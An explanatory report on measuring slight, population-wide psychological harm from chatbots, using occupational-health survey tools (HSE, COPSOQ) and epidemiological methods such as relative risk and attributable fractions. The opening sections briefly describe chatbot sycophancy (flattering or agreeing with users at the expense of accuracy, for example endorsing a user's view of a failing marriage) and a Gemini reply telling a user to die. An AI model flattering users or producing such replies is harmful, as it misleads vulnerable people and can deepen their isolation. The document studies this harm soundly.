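# Measuring Diffuse Psychological Harm from Conversational AI at Population Scale

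## What diffuse psychological harm is and why case counts miss it

Diffuse psychological harm is a slight worsening of mental state across a large population. It shows up in averages and rates, but rarely in a person whom a doctor or relative could identify as harmed. It is relevant to chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini because a great many people use them and most of their possible effects on a user's mood would be slight. Occupational health has faced a similar problem for decades. A crushing workload or a bullying manager seldom leads to an accident report, yet both can make a workforce ill. Specialists call these psychosocial hazards, meaning features of how work is designed or run, or by extension features of a product, that can cause psychological harm.

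A reasonable estimate is that on the order of a billion people use conversational AI. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives 1.2 billion weekly users. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google's parent company Alphabet, put the Gemini app at 1 billion users in October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reported that this was a monthly figure, up 350 million in a year. None of these figures is a head count. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points to a footnote in a 2025 usage study by OpenAI and academic researchers, whose method counted logins and, for visitors who did not log in, browser cookies, so a person with two accounts could count twice. Many people also use both products, so the totals cannot be added together.

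### From hazard to outcome

A hazard has no effect until someone is exposed to it, and the effect depends partly on who that person is. It helps to think of this process as a chain with four links.

The hazard comes first. In a call centre, it might be software that puts through the next call as soon as the last one ends, so staff can't control their pace. In a chatbot, it might be sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate.

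Exposure is the intensity, frequency and duration of a person's contact with the hazard. Someone who has worked those phones full time for two years has had far more exposure than a temp who covered them for two weeks. Someone who spends two hours a night describing a failing marriage to a chatbot, and gets agreement every time, meets far more flattery than someone who asks it for recipes on Sundays.

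The person then appraises the situation, judging whether it is a threat and whether they can cope with it. One call handler sees a busy season where a colleague with a warning on file sees a path to dismissal. Similarly, one chatbot user discounts the praise as automatic politeness, while another takes it as the only honest opinion they can get.

The outcome is the important change in the person, such as depression, loneliness or loss of functioning. For the call handler, it could be burnout, which the World Health Organization's disease classification attributes to "chronic workplace stress that has not been successfully managed". The chatbot user could stop calling the sister who disagreed with her and become lonelier.

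Distinguishing the links matters because the data that are easy to collect usually measure only one of them. Minutes of use measure exposure, but crudely, since they omit what the chatbot wrote. A survey question about whether the chatbot upset the user measures the user's appraisal.

In *From Lived Experience to Insight* (2024), Chandra, Naik and colleagues surveyed 283 people who had already suffered a negative psychological effect from a chatbot, nearly all of whom had lived experience of mental health problems. From their accounts, the researchers identified 19 AI behaviours, 21 psychological impacts and 15 kinds of context in the user's life that shape how the behaviours lead to the impacts. About half of the 290 incidents interfered with daily activities, and 7.6% had effects lasting up to a year or more. The study describes how chatbots harm people, but it can't show how many users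 they harm, because only people who had already been harmed could take part.

The outcome link needs splitting further, since people use "harm" for at least three different things.

Lower wellbeing is a gradual drop in mood, satisfaction or sense of connection, and small changes can pass without anyone mentioning them. Emotional dependence, which OpenAI calls emotional reliance, is an attachment to a chatbot that displaces relationships, obligations or wellbeing. A dependent user may say that they feel fine, or better than before. Acute distress is a crisis that happens at an identifiable time, such as a panic attack or suicidal thinking. It is the outcome most likely to appear in a hospital record or a newspaper, but its appearance in a chat log doesn't establish its cause, because people in crisis also go to chatbots for help. A product could plausibly calm people in the moment and make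 them more dependent over a year, and a single score for "mental health impact" would offset one effect against the other.

### Rose's population argument

The reason to worry about slight effects comes from the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose. In 1985 he separated two questions that medicine tends to merge, why a particular patient fell ill and why a population has so much of the illness. The answers can differ. A small risk to very many people can produce more cases than a large risk to a few, as Rose illustrated with Down's syndrome. In his figures, mothers under 30 had a risk of 0.7 per 1,000 births, against 34.6 per 1,000 for the oldest mothers. The younger women still had 51% of the affected babies, because they had 78% of all babies, while mothers of 40 and over had 13% of the affected babies.

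Prevention can target the few people at high risk or try to lower everyone's risk a little. *Establishing a Theory-Based Multi-Level Approach for Primary Prevention of Mental Disorders* applies this distinction to young people's mental health, and notes that Rose considered the population-wide strategy more "radical" but compatible with targeting those at high risk.

Suppose that scores on a distress questionnaire follow a normal curve and that 10% of people score above the threshold for concern, which puts the threshold 1.28 standard deviations above the average. If chatbots raise everyone's distress score by 0.05 standard deviations, the threshold is only 1.23 standard deviations above the new average, and 10.9% of people are over it. That is about 9 million more people per billion users. A severe fault that struck one user in a thousand and raised that user's chance of being over the threshold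 from 10% to 60% would be widely reported, but it would add only half a million people per billion.

Nobody would notice a shift of 0.05 standard deviations in their own distress. The K6, a widely used six-question distress scale, runs from 0 to 24. *Distribution of psychological distress is stable in recent decades* (Tomitaka, Kawasaki and colleagues, 2019) reports a standard deviation of about 3.9 in American survey data, so the shift would be about a fifth of a point. That is equivalent to one person in five answering one question one step worse. The national average varied between 2.2 and 2.8 from 1997 to 2017 with no clear trend, so a shift of that size would also be indistinguishable from ordinary variation in a national survey.

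Counting cases does no better, however carefully it is done. Of the 109 million people per billion who are now over the threshold, 100 million would have been there anyway. The attributable fraction, meaning the share of an outcome that would not occur without the exposure (if the link is causal), is about 8%. A doctor who sees one of these patients can't tell whether a chatbot made the difference. Many affected people are also never counted as cases. Tomitaka and colleagues cite a sensitivity of 0.34 for the K6 at its usual cut-off for severe distress, which means the test misses nearly two thirds of people with common mental disorders. Its specificity, the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged, is 0.96.

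Near-universal use also makes the harm more difficult to detect. Rose pointed out that if everyone smoked twenty cigarettes a day, studies comparing the sick with the healthy would lead us to conclude that lung cancer was genetic. As more people use chatbots, fewer comparable non-users remain to measure them against.

The example rests on assumptions that need checking, including that distress scores follow a normal curve and that everyone's score moves by the same amount in the same direction. Real distress scores cluster near zero and tail off to the right, and Tomitaka and colleagues found that an exponential curve fits all but the lowest scores well. The table reworks the calculation, always starting with 10% of people above the threshold.

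| Change in scores | Share above threshold | Change per billion users |
|---|---|---|
| Normal curve, everyone 0.05 SD worse | 10.9% | 9.1 million more |
| Normal curve, everyone 0.05 SD better | 9.2% | 8.5 million fewer |
| Normal curve, average unchanged, spread 5% wider | 11.1% | 11.1 million more |
| Exponential curve, everyone 0.05 SD worse | 10.5% | 5.1 million more |
| Exponential curve, every score 5% higher | 11.2% | 11.6 million more |

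The answer stays in the millions throughout. The same argument applies to benefits: a chatbot that cheered everyone up by an equally imperceptible amount would spare some 8.5 million people per billion, and case counts would miss that too. The middle row is perhaps the most difficult for researchers. If a chatbot helps some users and hurts others equally, more people still end up in trouble, but the average doesn't change, so a study that reports only the average change would find no effect.

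The phrase "9 million more people" can also mislead. It refers to people who were just below the threshold and are now just above it, having moved by the same small amount as everyone else, not to people who went from well to ill. The figure matters for health only if the risk of illness rises with scores. Tomitaka and colleagues describe that relationship as continuous, which supports the argument but also means that the threshold is a convenience for counting and that risk does not jump there.

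Two studies suggest that whole populations do move in this way. Anderson, Huppert and Rose (1993), in *Normality, deviance and minor psychiatric morbidity in the community*, divided a British sample of 6,317 people into groups and found that a group's average distress score closely tracked the share of its members above the threshold. From one group to another, the whole distribution of scores shifted up or down. Part of this relationship is arithmetic, because the people above the threshold also count toward the average. Whittington and Huppert (1996), in *Changes in the prevalence of psychiatric disorder in a community*, provided a better test by following a general population sample for seven years. They found the same relationship in changes over time, with a one-point fall in the average score on a 30-item questionnaire accompanied by a 6% fall in the prevalence of disorder.

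The American data give some reason for doubt. The distribution of K6 scores hardly changed over two decades that included a deep recession and the arrival of the smartphone. Tomitaka and colleagues suspect that something holds distress steady across a population. Opposing influences may instead have cancelled out, with increased treatment masking increased strain. Tomitaka and colleagues also mention a Taiwanese study in which common mental disorders doubled between 1990 and 2010 as unemployment and divorce rose, so large shifts seem possible. Whether a chatbot could cause even a small shift is an empirical question that the arithmetic above doesn't answer.

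### Whether psychological harm is a safety matter

Safety engineers working on aircraft or nuclear plants have traditionally defined harm as physical harm to people, property and, more recently, the environment. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025) argues that for AI the definition should also include psychological harm, but no other kind. It gives examples of AI systems that have caused psychological harm or could. Google's Gemini once answered a routine question by telling the user to die. Dora, an automated telephone assistant that holds consultations with patients of Britain's National Health Service, may wear out clinicians by taking the easy cases and leaving them only the hard ones. The paper also cites a precedent from social media regulation, Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023, which defines harm as "physical or psychological".

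They define psychological harm as emotional or mental suffering or distress, and they deliberately set a low threshold. Temporary frustration, sadness and anger all count, as do new or worsening mental illnesses. They think a higher threshold, such as a diagnosis, would not reflect what users experience.

Ordinary frustration counts as psychological harm by this standard, and a regulator who counted every episode would have no time for the serious ones. Fearnley and colleagues reply that a system can cause harm in this sense without being unsafe. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it is, and a system is unsafe only if the risk is unacceptable, so a chatbot that sometimes annoys people can still be safe.

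That reply holds by definition, but it depends on what counts as "unacceptable", which is hard to decide for diffuse harm. In the example above, the risk to any one user is tiny, but millions of people are affected in total. Fearnley and colleagues leave it to risk assessment to decide what is acceptable and give no rule for a case like that. The technique they use as an illustration, the bow-tie diagram, puts an undesired event in the middle, with causes on one side and consequences on the other. This works for a toxic reply but not for a slow drift in loneliness, which has no event to put in the middle.

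Fearnley and colleagues exclude systemic harms, such as the erosion of democratic norms, from AI safety because existing methods can't assess harms that are indirect, slow and entangled with outside causes. They quote the philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained that "safety" had come to include "pretty much all values under the sun". But a slight loss of wellbeing across a billion people is also indirect, slow and entangled with outside causes, so their definition includes it as a psychological harm and excludes it because it behaves like a systemic one.

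The worry about frustration also matters in practice, because the choice of threshold can outweigh everything else in the result. *Poor Separation of Clinical Symptom Profiles by DSM-5 Disorder Criteria* found that 40.1% of respondents had no clinical symptoms under a strict severity cut-off, and 25.9% had more than five. Loosening the cut-off by one point changed those shares to 24.0% and 44.4%. Symptom counts tailed off smoothly, with no natural gap between people with a disorder and everyone else. A small change to a scoring rule can therefore move a headline figure by many times the 0.9 percentage points in Rose's kind of shift. A low threshold does little harm when researchers keep it fixed to compare groups, or the same people over time, but it makes a bare claim that some percentage of users "experienced harm" very misleading.

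### Indicators and validity

Policymakers deciding whether to wait for a solid count of harm face what the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the "evidence dilemma". Acting early can lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed. Choosing what to measure is partly choosing how much of each risk to accept.

A lagging indicator is a count of harm that has already happened, such as days of sick leave for stress or reports of users in crisis. It measures what people care about, but it comes late and misses most diffuse harm.

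A leading indicator measures conditions that come before harm and can be changed in time to prevent it. Two candidates are the share of shifts that run short of staff and the rate at which a chatbot endorses bad decisions in test conversations. Either one is a leading indicator only if later harm rises and falls with it.

Construct validity is whether an instrument measures what it is meant to measure. A scale of emotional dependence that gives high scores to everyone who uses a chatbot all day for work has poor construct validity, because it mostly measures heavy use.

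A score has predictive validity if it forecasts a later, separately measured outcome. A dependence scale would have it if people who scored high in January had fewer close friendships by December, as measured by something other than the same questionnaire. An instrument can have predictive validity without construct validity. For example, hours of use at three in the morning might forecast depression fairly well but mainly measure insomnia.

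## How workplaces survey psychosocial hazards

Employers usually measure psychosocial hazards by giving staff a questionnaire about their jobs. Each person rates aspects of the job such as their workload and how much say they have in it. The employer averages the answers for a team or department and compares the result with a benchmark. The average could serve as a leading indicator, because the employer can act on it, for example by changing a rota, before anyone goes off sick. *Assessing the Risk of Stress in Organizations* (Wood, Ghezzi and colleagues, 2019) cites a review that found 33 instruments for measuring job characteristics, most of them questionnaires. Two widely used instruments are the Management Standards Indicator Tool, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), and the Copenhagen Psychosocial Questionnaire (COPSOQ).

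### Two theories of harmful work

The American sociologist Robert Karasek published the demand-control model in 1979. Demands are the amount of work, its required pace and the conflicts within it. Control is a say in how to do the work and the chance to use and develop skills. The model predicts the most strain where demands are high and control is low, as for a call handler with a script, fixed breaks and a constant queue of calls. A surgeon may be under as much pressure but has more control, and Karasek expected people with high control to learn from demanding work rather than fall ill from it. Later versions added support from managers and colleagues, and predicted the worst effects for people with high demands, low control and little support.

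Researchers disagree about how demands and control combine to affect strain. High demands and low control may each add strain separately, or control may act as a buffer, so that heavy demands do little damage to people who can decide how to meet them. If the buffer theory is right, an employer could reduce strain by giving workers more say in how they work, without cutting their workload.

The medical sociologist Johannes Siegrist proposed the effort-reward imbalance model in 1996. Effort includes time pressure, interruptions and responsibility. Reward includes pay, esteem, promotion prospects and job security. The harmful combination is high effort with low reward, because the worker keeps their side of a bargain and the employer does not. Siegrist added a personal variable, overcommitment, which is a tendency to take on too much and be unable to switch off. Researchers often express the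 imbalance as a ratio:

average effort score ÷ average reward score

A value above 1 counts as an imbalance. That cut-off is a convention, since effort and reward have no common unit.

The same job can rate differently under different models. A junior lawyer who plans her own day but works until midnight for a promotion that never comes has plenty of control but little reward. Her job would rate as fairly safe under Karasek's model but not under Siegrist's.

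### The HSE Indicator Tool

The tool from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, follows the extended version of Karasek's model, with extra areas for relationships, roles and change. Its developers gave a 100-item questionnaire to 3,147 people and cut it to 35 items using factor analysis, a statistical method that groups items whose answers rise and fall together.

Houdmont (2025), in *Questionnaire Review*, describes the scoring. People answer about the past six months, choosing from five options that run from "never" to "always" for 23 items and from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" for the other 12. Each answer scores 1 to 5, with negative statements reversed so that a high score is always good. A high Demands score therefore means the demands are manageable. The score for an area is the average of its items.

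The benchmarks below come from HSE's *Overall benchmarking report 2024/25* (2025), which covers 65,715 responses in 272 assessments. A quarter of assessments fall below the lower quartile.

| Area | Items | Typical statement, paraphrased | Mean | Lower quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demands | 8 | My deadlines are impossible (reversed) | 3.24 | 3.09 |
| Control | 6 | I choose when to take a break | 3.66 | 3.49 |
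| Managers' support | 5 | I get supportive feedback | 3.77 | 3.65 |
| Peer support | 4 | Colleagues help me when I need it | 3.99 | 3.87 |
| Relationships | 4 | People bully me at work (reversed) | 4.12 | 4.00 |
| Role | 5 | I know what my duties are | 4.17 | 4.03 |
| Change | 3 | I have enough chances to question managers about changes | 3.25 | 3.02 |

Raw scores are misleading without a benchmark. A team that scores 3.4 for Demands and 3.9 for Role is above average on Demands but in the bottom quarter on Role, though it would seem to have a workload problem from the raw scores alone.

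However, the benchmark only shows what is usual among organisations that chose to use the tool, and HSE warns that an above-average score doesn't necessarily mean good performance. In the emergency services, the upper quartile for Control is 3.43, based on only six assessments. A fire service that scored 3.45 would be in the top quarter of its sector but the bottom quarter of employers overall. Comparison with an average can't reveal a hazard that everyone shares, as in Rose's example of the universal smoker.

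The averages also hide the combination that worried Karasek, heavy demands with little control. Suppose half of a team has that combination, scoring 2 for both Demands and Control, and the other half scores 4 for both. The team averages 3 in both areas. Another team could get the same averages if half its members had heavy demands with high control and the rest had light demands with low control, even though nobody in that team would have the harmful combination. A manager with only the seven averages would need the individual answers to distinguish the two teams.

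### COPSOQ

COPSOQ covers more ground. Researchers at Denmark's national research centre for the working environment developed it, and *The Copenhagen Psychosocial Questionnaire* (2005) presented it with a survey of 1,858 Danish employees. An international network now maintains it. Burr, Berthelsen and colleagues (2019), in *The Third Version of the Copenhagen Psychosocial Questionnaire*, introduced the current version, COPSOQ III. Its domains are:

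- demands at work
- work organisation and job content
- relationships and leadership
- the fit between the work and the person, including job insecurity and conflict with private life
- social capital, which means trust and fairness
- offensive behaviour, such as bullying and threats
- health and wellbeing

Every national version of the Copenhagen Psychosocial Questionnaire must include a set of core items, and each country's team adds others. *Validation of the Copenhagen Psychosocial Questionnaire Version III and Establishment of Benchmarks* (Berthelsen, Westerlund and colleagues, 2020) describes a Swedish version whose 76 items, 32 of them core, cover 33 dimensions. Workers report, for example, how often they get behind with their work, whether they can influence how much work they get, and whether management appreciates their work.

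Most items have five options, ranging for example from "never/hardly ever" to "always", which are scored 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. A dimension's score is the average of its items, and the Swedish researchers discard the score if the person answered fewer than half of the items. A higher score means more of what the dimension is named after, so 70 is good for Influence but bad for Quantitative Demands. HSE's tool scores demands in the opposite direction, so someone used to it could easily misread a COPSOQ demands score.

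Unlike HSE's benchmarks, the Swedish ones come from a random sample of the workforce. The average score for Influence is 50.2, with managers at 62.1 and machine operators at 41.0. A factory could therefore score about the same as other factories and still be well below the national average.

COPSOQ's developers drew on several theories, including Karasek's and Siegrist's models, and have added items as new theories appeared. Burr and colleagues added a question about satisfaction with pay to cover a part of Siegrist's model missing from earlier versions. They also made unnecessary tasks a separate dimension, following a newer theory that people can experience such work as an insult. Wood and colleagues point out that HSE's tool has no items on pay or job security, so it would capture little of the junior lawyer's main complaint.

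### One assessment from start to finish

Suppose a call centre has 24 handlers who share a rota and a supervisor. They make a sensible group to survey because a manager can change the rota for all of them at once. If the employer combined them with the sales staff, a problem with the rota would be harder to see, and if it split them into shifts of six, managers could guess who had said what. HSE's *FAQs for Stress Indicator Tool* (2019) explains that the online version releases no results until at least ten people have answered.

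The employer tells the handlers why it is running the survey and what will happen afterwards. The COPSOQ International Network's *COPSOQ III. Guidelines and questionnaire* (2021) tells employers never to start an assessment unless they clearly intend to act on it. It also requires anonymity and gives employees the right to see and discuss the results. HSE's early user manual estimates that its questionnaire takes 13 minutes and notes that response rates are much higher when people can complete it during work time.

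Twenty handlers reply, and their average score for Control is 2.60, well below the lower quartile of 3.49. The table shows the average for each item, along with the results of a second survey a year later.

| Control item, paraphrased | First survey | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| I choose when to take a break | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| I have a say in how fast I work | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| I choose how to do my work | 3.3 | 3.3 |
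| I choose what I do at work | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| I have some say over the way I work | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| My working hours can be flexible | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| **Control score** | **2.60** | **3.10** |

The first survey shows roughly where the problem is, and the call handlers explain it in a discussion group. The scheduling software sets their breaks to the minute and posts shifts only five days ahead, so nobody can book a dentist's appointment. They also say they have to stay on the line with abusive callers, which no survey item covers.

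The manager now posts shifts four weeks ahead and lets handlers swap them with one another and choose their breaks within a two-hour window. Handlers may also end an abusive call after one warning. The team repeats the survey after a year, following the COPSOQ network's advice to wait one to two years, and again receives 20 replies.

Almost all of the improvement comes from breaks and working hours, which the new rota was supposed to affect. Pace has hardly changed because the software still puts through the next call as soon as the last one ends. The team is still in the bottom quarter for Control, so the employer has more to do.

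The rise of 0.50 is probably not just chance. If individual Control scores have a standard deviation of 0.7, the average of 20 people has a standard error of about 0.16, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.22. The rise is a little more than twice that standard error.

Other explanations are harder to rule out. The unhappiest handlers may have left, and because the answers are anonymous, the employer can't match each person's first and second responses. A team singled out for an unusually low score will also tend to score closer to the average next time, even if nothing changes. A similar team that kept the old rota would give the employer a comparison.

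### Why the questions are about the job

The manager in this example changed the rota and did not send anyone to a resilience course. Wood and colleagues describe a hospital director who asked one of them for help with burnout among nurses. The director emphasised that the nurses' working environment was especially stressful, but requested one-to-one counselling rather than changes to that environment. Wood and colleagues think this mistake is common. HSE's tool measures hazards, or stressors, so a poor score indicates a risk of stress, not how stressed people already are.

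Answers to questions about the job suggest what to change. A symptom questionnaire might have shown that the handlers were exhausted, but it would not have pointed to their breaks. Workers can also report that they have no say over their breaks without revealing to their employer that they are depressed.

There is also a statistical reason. Colleagues are more likely to have similar job conditions than similar health, because health depends on a great deal besides their employer. Berthelsen and colleagues estimated that, across 51 Swedish workplaces, where people worked explained 28% of the variation in their answers about emotional demands, 12% for influence and 5% for stress, but only 2% for self-rated health. A difference in average health between two workplaces therefore mostly reflects who happens to work there.

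Workplaces read the results by group for the same reason. A gloomy person may rate the same job worse than a cheerful person would, and averaging over a team removes much of that difference. Averaging doesn't help when everyone's mood has changed together, for example in the week after redundancies.

COPSOQ is a partial exception because it includes scales for stress, burnout and general health. These help researchers relate conditions to outcomes, but Berthelsen and colleagues say the questionnaire's main purpose is still to capture workplace conditions. Researchers who measure conditions still have to show that poor job scores predict illness. A chatbot survey of this kind would ask users how often the chatbot disagrees with them rather than how lonely they feel.

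### How far the scores can be trusted

The usual test of reliability is Cronbach's alpha, which measures how strongly the answers to a scale's items correlate. Researchers generally want at least 0.70. Houdmont reports that HSE's areas consistently exceed that, and nearly all the Swedish COPSOQ scales do too. A high alpha shows that the items measure something in common, though not necessarily what the scale is meant to measure.

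For a group average, it matters more whether the average would stay much the same if different members of the group had answered. That depends on the number of people, *n*, and the share of variation that lies between workplaces, *r*:

reliability of the average = *nr* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With the Swedish figure of 12% for influence, a score based on ten people has a reliability of 0.58, which Berthelsen and colleagues would class as moderate. Reaching 0.75, their threshold for good, takes 22 people. For self-rated health, where the figure is 2%, it would take 147. HSE's minimum of ten therefore does more to protect anonymity than to ensure accuracy, and a small team's score is best treated as a reason to talk to the team.

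Wood and colleagues tested the HSE tool on 66,188 employees in 775 Italian organisations. They measured agreement with an index that is 1 when everyone in an organisation gives the same answer and 0 when answers vary as much as random choices would. The items scored between 0.78 and 0.96, which counts as strong agreement. Random choice is an easy standard to beat, though, because most people avoid the extremes. By the stricter measure used in Sweden, differences between organisations accounted for 14% to 28% of the variation, so most of the variation was between colleagues in the same organisation.

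The same study found that the seven areas are separate factors, both for individuals and for organisations. But some are hard to tell apart at the organisation level. Managers' support and support for change had a correlation of 0.95, so an organisation that scores badly on one will nearly always score badly on the other. Wood and colleagues also recommend a statistical model that allows for disagreement within each organisation, instead of the simple averages that employers normally use.

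Low response rates can make these survey results misleading. In its manual, HSE calls a rate above 50% adequate and one above 70% good, while the COPSOQ network treats a rate below 60% as a possible sign that workers are not engaged. In Sweden, 77% of staff replied to the workplace surveys, but only 31% replied to the national survey that produced the benchmarks. If the people who didn't reply would have scored 20 points lower for influence than those who did, the workplace averages would be about 5 points too high and the national benchmark about 14 points too high. Berthelsen and colleagues treat a difference of 5 to 10 points as the smallest that matters.

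Weighting the national results by age, sex, income and education barely changed the benchmarks, which suggests that imbalances in those four characteristics did not distort them much. The weighting can't correct for the absence of people who were too overworked to fill in a questionnaire.

Translation causes subtler problems. HSE's tool exists in 19 languages and COPSOQ in more than 25. Burr and colleagues found that earlier English versions of COPSOQ items on influence and emotional demands didn't match the Danish originals well, so they replaced the English versions. They also rewrote the questions about support, because people who never needed help could give the same answer as people who needed it and didn't get it.

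Tests of the new version covered 23,361 employees in six countries, and most scales were reliable in most countries. That reliability doesn't make the national averages comparable. The Canadian, French and Spanish data came from national random samples, while the German, Swedish and Turkish data came from companies, and the mix of occupations differed widely. Even with matched samples, people in identical conditions might answer differently because a phrase is stronger in one language than in another. Berthelsen and colleagues say this still needs testing.

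### Hazards the questionnaires miss

A questionnaire can only measure hazards that its developers thought of, and they may not keep all of those. When HSE's developers cut their 100 items to 35, they dropped the ones that didn't correlate well enough with the rest. This makes the scales more consistent, but it also makes items about a hazard that occurs on its own more likely to be dropped. The developers also dropped a planned area for organisational culture because they saw it as underlying the other areas. A separate scale, Psychosocial Safety Climate, measures part of that culture with questions about how much priority senior managers give to mental health.

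Houdmont gives the example of vets, for whom euthanasia is an important part of the job. A study that used HSE's tool on vets could measure their workload and support, but had no item on euthanasia. Employers can add their own questions, but have no benchmark for them. A broad item can sometimes pick up an unlisted hazard. COPSOQ's question about emotionally disturbing situations would probably register euthanasia, but the employer would have to ask the vets what the situations were.

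Questionnaires also lag behind changes in working life. COPSOQ had no dimension for cyberbullying until its third version, published in 2019. In the Swedish survey, 2.7% of workers reported cyberbullying, and managers reported it most often. Researchers at the University of Hull have written additional questions about home and hybrid working for HSE's tool. TSO's *Stress Indicator Tool (SIT)* reports that these questions were tested with over 3,000 public-sector workers.

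The next gap in these surveys may be software that supervises staff. *AI Systems at Work* (Karimova, 2026) cites a survey of 6,047 mid-level managers in six high-income countries, 74% of whom said their firm used at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate employees. Neither HSE's tool nor COPSOQ has a scale for surveillance. Constant monitoring might lower the scores for control or trust, but an employer who saw only those scores could easily blame the supervisor.

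Averages can also conceal a hazard that the survey asks about. If one person in a team of 20 is bullied and gives the worst possible answer to all four Relationships items, while everyone else gives the best, the team scores 4.80, well within the top quarter of HSE's benchmark. COPSOQ partly avoids this by reporting offensive behaviour as the percentage of people who experience it, which was 10.3% for bullying in Sweden. Group averages suit hazards that affect most of a team a little, but an employer needs another channel, such as a confidential complaints process, for those that affect one person.

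## How workplace scores are linked to illness

A poor score on a job questionnaire indicates a health risk only if people with poor scores later fall ill more often than people with good ones. Epidemiologists test this with cohort studies. They survey workers who don't yet have an illness, follow them for years and compare how many in each group develop it. They then use that comparison to estimate the share of all cases linked to poor scores, and from that share, the worldwide death tolls reported in the news.

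### From a score to a relative risk

Researchers first have to decide who counts as exposed. Most of the evidence concerns job strain, the combination of high demands and low control in Karasek's model. Researchers usually find the median scores for demands and control among a study's participants, then count anyone with above-median demands and below-median control as having job strain. Because these cutoffs are relative, if every job in the study became harder by the same amount, the medians would move too, and the share of people with job strain would stay the same.

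The IPD-Work Consortium, which pools individual records from European cohort studies, used this definition to study heart disease. *Job strain as a risk factor for coronary heart disease* (Kivimäki, Nyberg and colleagues, 2012) combined 13 cohorts with more than 190,000 participants, of whom 15% had job strain. Those workers were 1.23 times as likely as the others to develop coronary heart disease, a ratio called the relative risk (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 1.37).

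The consortium included cohorts that had never published a result on the question. The relative risk was 1.16 in those cohorts, compared with 1.43 in the cohorts that had published. Striking results seem to have been more likely to be published, so a review of the published literature alone would have exaggerated the risk.

The consortium later did the same for depression. *Job strain as a risk factor for clinical depression* (Madsen, Nyberg and colleagues, 2017) linked survey answers from 14 cohorts in Denmark, Sweden, Finland and Britain to hospital records. The researchers published their analysis plan beforehand, so they could not choose a definition of job strain after seeing which gave the best result.

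| | People | First hospital treatment for depression | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job strain | 20,008 | 196 | 0.98% |
| No job strain | 100,203 | 786 | 0.78% |

The ratio of the two shares is 1.25. Adjusting for age, sex and whether people lived with a partner raised it to 1.27, with an interval of 1.04 to 1.55. Madsen and colleagues also pooled six published studies, with 27,461 people and 914 cases, and got a much higher ratio of 1.77. Publication bias may again explain part of the gap. The published studies also diagnosed most cases by interview, which picks up milder depression that never reaches a hospital, and job strain may matter more for milder cases.

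The estimated link between job strain and heart disease has weakened since 2012. *The demands–control–support work stress model and risk of ischemic heart disease* (Bonde, Skaaby and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 studies and found a pooled relative risk of 1.14 across the 21 that measured job strain. For heart attacks alone, it was 1.08.

Neither review supports the theory that control acts as a buffer against heavy demands. If it did, high demands and low control together would do more harm than their separate effects predict. Madsen and colleagues found no such interaction, and in their data low control predicted depression while high demands did not. None of the three heart disease studies that tested for an interaction found a significant one.

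### The attributable fraction

The depression table also shows how many cases job strain might account for. If the 20,008 people with job strain had fallen ill at the same rate as everyone else, about 157 of them would have needed hospital treatment instead of 196. The excess is 39 people, or 4.0% of all 982 cases, which is the attributable fraction if the link is causal.

Researchers can calculate it without the individual counts:

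attributable fraction = *p*(*RR* − 1) ÷ (1 + *p*(*RR* − 1))

Here *p* is the share of the population exposed and *RR* is the relative risk. The formula follows from setting an unexposed person's risk at 1. An exposed person's risk is then *RR*, and the population's average risk is 1 + *p*(*RR* − 1). The exposure accounts for *p*(*RR* − 1) of that average.

For job strain and heart disease, the share of workers exposed (*p*) is 0.15 and the relative risk (*RR*) is 1.23. The excess is 0.15 × 0.23 = 0.0345, and dividing by 1.0345 gives an attributable fraction of 3.3%. Kivimäki and colleagues report 3.4%, and the difference is due to rounding.

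At the same relative risk, the job would be responsible for fewer than one in five cases of heart disease even among people with job strain (0.23 ÷ 1.23, or 19%). The formula compares actual cases with those expected if nobody were exposed. That comparison is awkward when exposure is defined relative to a median, because some people would still have above-median demands and below-median control however much work improved.

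Attributable fractions for different hazards also can't simply be added, because the same job often has more than one hazard. Suppose that job strain and low reward are really two names for the same hazard, which has an attributable fraction of 10% for some illness. Adding their fractions would give 20%, when the true figure is 10%. Niedhammer, Sultan-Taïeb and Chastang (2024), in *The overall fractions of coronary heart diseases and depression*, allowed for overlaps among five hazards in 35 European countries. They attributed 8.1% of coronary heart disease (interval 2.0% to 13.9%) and 26.3% of depression (16.2% to 35.5%) to the five together. These intervals are wide, and they don't account for possible bias in the underlying relative risks.

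### What else could produce the association

Common method variance is a false correlation that arises when exposure and outcome are both measured from the same person's answers. Suppose that job conditions had no effect on depression, but a general tendency to gloominess accounted for a fifth of the variation in people's answers about each. The two scores would still have a correlation of 0.2. In a survey of several thousand workers, a correlation of that size would easily be statistically significant.

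Health registers remove part of the problem, because a hospital diagnosis doesn't depend on how the patient felt while filling in a questionnaire years earlier. But registers miss people who never seek treatment. In Madsen and colleagues' study, the workers still described their own jobs, so someone who was already becoming depressed could have rated their job harshly and gone into hospital two years later.

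Illness can affect the score, which is called reverse causation. Researchers can look for it by surveying the same people more than once. In eight of the depression cohorts, people with job strain but no depressive symptoms were 1.39 times as likely as others to have symptoms at the next survey. But people with symptoms and no job strain were 1.46 times as likely to report job strain later. Depressed people may see the same job more negatively, or they may end up in worse jobs, and researchers can't tell which from the survey.

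Another check is to exclude anyone who falls ill soon after the first survey, since they may already have been ill when they answered it. When Kivimäki and colleagues excluded heart disease cases from the first three years, the relative risk rose to 1.31, so undiagnosed heart disease probably does not explain the original result. The test is less reassuring for depression, which can recur throughout a person's life.

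A more drastic remedy is to ignore what people say about their own jobs. A job-exposure matrix gives each occupation an average score for demands and control, usually from a separate survey. Every bus driver gets the same score, whatever their mood. A smaller-scale version gives each worker the average score of their team, ideally leaving out the worker's own answers.

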